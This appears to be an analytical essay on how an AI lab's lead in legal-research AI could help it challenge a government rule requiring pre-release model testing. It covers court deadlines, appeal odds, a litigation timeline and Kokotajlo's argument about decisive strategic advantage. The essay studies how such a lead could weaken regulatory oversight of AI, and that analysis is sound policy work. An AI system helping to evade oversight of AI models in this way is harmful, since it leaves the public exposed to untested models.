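Courts can be very strict about deadlines. In *Bowles v. Russell* (2007), a judge mistakenly gave Bowles, a prisoner, 17 days to file a notice of appeal when the rules allowed 14. He filed on the sixteenth day, and the Supreme Court held that this was too late. Judges have more discretion over a late argument than over a deadline of that kind, and can consider a new point if they see good reason to. Nobody can forfeit an objection that the court lacks jurisdiction, and a party that won in the lower court can usually defend its win on any ground the record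 supports. That last exception helps an agency less, because an agency has to defend its order on the reasons it originally gave.

The lab can forfeit arguments too. If its model improves in month five, the new version may find an objection that the lab should have raised in its opening brief. But the lab starts with the better tool, so it probably misses fewer arguments.

Extra time helps the agency because the lab's opening brief is fixed once filed, while the agency's tools keep improving. If the lab is six months ahead and the agency has one month to answer, the agency writes its answer with a model five months behind the one used for the brief. A three-month extension from the court cuts that gap to two months and lowers *k* for that exchange from 2.6 to 1.5. The lab still writes the reply brief with its newest model, but it generally can't raise new arguments there.

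Simply postponing the order wouldn't have this effect. If the agency waited six months to issue it, the lab would have a newer model by then and would still be six months ahead.

### How an early win comes undone

Appeal is the quickest route, but federal appeals courts reverse at most about one in ten of the decisions they review. The government probably does better because it chooses its appeals carefully. If the lab wins its first case in an appeals court, only the full court or the Supreme Court can reverse the decision, and both accept very few cases.

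Overruling an established precedent is harder, particularly one that interprets a statute. In *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), the Supreme Court kept a 1964 rule on patent royalties that many economists thought was wrong. The justices required a special reason to overrule it, beyond thinking the earlier Court was wrong, partly because Congress could change the statute.

Congress rarely overrides the Supreme Court's reading of a statute. In *End of the Dialogue?* (2013), the law professor Richard Hasen counted an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990, 5.8 in the 1990s and fewer than three from 2001 to 2012. In that last period the Court decided about 150 cases every two years, so Congress overrode around one in 50. Some of those cases were constitutional, and an ordinary statute could not have overridden them. Matthew Christiansen and William Eskridge used a broader definition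 in 2014 and counted more overrides, but they also found a steep fall after 1998.

Even when Congress overrides a court ruling, it takes time. In May 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about unequal pay. Congress changed the rule in January 2009, 20 months later, after an election. AI gets much more attention from Congress than most subjects of litigation, so the general rate of overrides may not apply to rulings that favor an AI lab. But the lab's allies in Congress would only have to block a bill, which is easier than passing one.

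Later AI could find mistakes in thousands of old rulings for very little money, but procedural rules protect those rulings. Since *Kemp v. United States* (2022), a party can ask a court to reopen a judgment because the judge made a legal mistake, but it has a year at most, and judges are reluctant to hear an argument that the party could have made the first time. An agency six months behind the lab might just get a judgment reopened, if the judge thought it had moved quickly enough.

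An argument that nobody made in one case is in principle still available in the next. In *Webster v. Fall* (1925), the Supreme Court said that a decision isn't a precedent on questions that nobody raised and the court didn't decide. Some lower courts are less open to reconsidering earlier decisions. In the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, a panel has to follow an earlier panel's holding even if the earlier judges never heard the best argument against it. A lab that could choose where to sue would have a reason to pick a court with that rule.

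Regulations are more open to later challenge than judgments. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the usual six-year limit for challenging a federal rule begins when the rule injures the challenger. A company founded in 2032 and injured that year by a rule from 2027 could therefore challenge it until 2038. If the lab had used its lead to get a favourable rule, a new competitor with much better AI might be able to undo it.

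### A testing rule and a six-month lead

Suppose the agency issues a final rule requiring labs to submit new models for government testing before release. The lab sues in an appeals court the next day and asks the judges to suspend the rule. The lab prepared the case with an internal model, and the agency will get an equally good one six months after the rule appears. The deadlines for briefs, motions and petitions in this table come from the standard federal rules, though courts can change most of these deadlines. The dates of the rulings and the oral argument are guesses.

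| Step | Time after the rule | Closed before the agency catches up? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's reasons for the rule | Day 0 | Yes |
| Agency's response to the request for suspension | Day 10 | Yes |
| Ruling on the request | Week 5 | Mostly; the court can lift a suspension later |
| Lab's opening brief | Day 80 | Yes, and it binds the lab too |
| Agency's brief | Day 110 | Yes; missing arguments are usually lost |
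| Lab's reply brief | Day 131 | Yes |
| Oral argument | Month 8 | No, but new arguments are rarely allowed |
| Decision | Month 11 | No |
| Request for rehearing | Month 12–13 | No |
| Request to the Supreme Court | Month 14 | No |
| New rule or new statute | Any time | No |

The lead therefore lasts through all the main written argument, but not until the decision. By month 11 the judges could have a research tool as good as the one the lab started with, so the agency's most important task before day 110 is to raise the right issues.

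In an urgent case, even a shorter lead could last from filing through oral argument. The D.C. Circuit heard argument in Anthropic's case 71 days after the company sued.

The week-five ruling on whether to suspend the rule may matter most. To get a suspension, the lab has to show that it is likely to win the case and that, without one, it would suffer harm that a later win couldn't repair. The judges also consider harm to others and the public interest. The agency has ten days to respond, using the weaker tool. If the lab wins the suspension but loses the case in month 11, it will have been free to release untested models for about ten months.

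The agency would therefore benefit from preparing its response to a suspension request before it publishes the rule. It could also put its best evidence of danger into the record, since the public interest counts in deciding whether to suspend the rule.

### Fast progress and slow institutions

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued that a short lead can be decisive even if AI improves gradually. Many people had assumed that gradual progress would keep rivals close enough to hold the leader in check. Kokotajlo's reasoning was that faster innovation shortens the lead a project needs. For example, if a 30-year lead in technology would once have let a country defeat all its rivals, a three-year lead would be enough once progress was ten times as fast.

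The argument depends on rivals not also catching up ten times as fast, which means the doubling time *d* has to shrink faster than the lag *L*. Public data give this some support. METR's estimated doubling time has fallen from seven months in its 2025 paper to 3.6 months, but the lag of open-weight models hasn't clearly shortened. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon Ergo 175. A constant four-month lag would have given a *k* of 1.5 at the old pace and gives 2.2 at the new one.

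Progress inside one lab may have accelerated further. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

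If legal productivity doubled every 1.8 months, a six-month lead would give a *k* of about 10 and a 91 percent chance of winning an otherwise even case. The lead would also grow if only the leading lab accelerated. If that lab made two months of ordinary progress every month, it would double a six-month lead in half a year. This scenario is the best case for Kokotajlo's argument, but other labs also use AI for research, so they have probably accelerated too.

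Curl and colleagues expect AI to spread slowly through legal work, and they argue that the pace of judges, lawyers and clients limits how much AI can speed up a dispute. This is a good objection to the idea that a lab could win everything before anyone reacted. If a court takes 11 months to decide, the agency has time to catch up, however quickly the lab's model works.

But slow adoption can also lengthen a lead when some organisations adopt faster than others. If labs take three months to learn to use a new model and agencies take two years, the agencies fall further behind, even if they can buy the same model on the day of release. A similar worry about courts, raised on TaxProf Blog, is that AI will entrench repeat players and rich litigants before judges have worked out a response.

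Kokotajlo was writing about power in general, where the leader can act as soon as it has the capability. In law, who benefits from speed depends on the procedural calendar. Faster AI progress makes a six-month lead more dangerous at steps that finish within weeks, such as a request to suspend a rule, but it can't make Congress pass a statute or a court issue its opinion. To gauge its exposure, an agency could record how long its lawyers take to make full use of a new model and compare that with the 10 or 30 days it will have to answer a brief.
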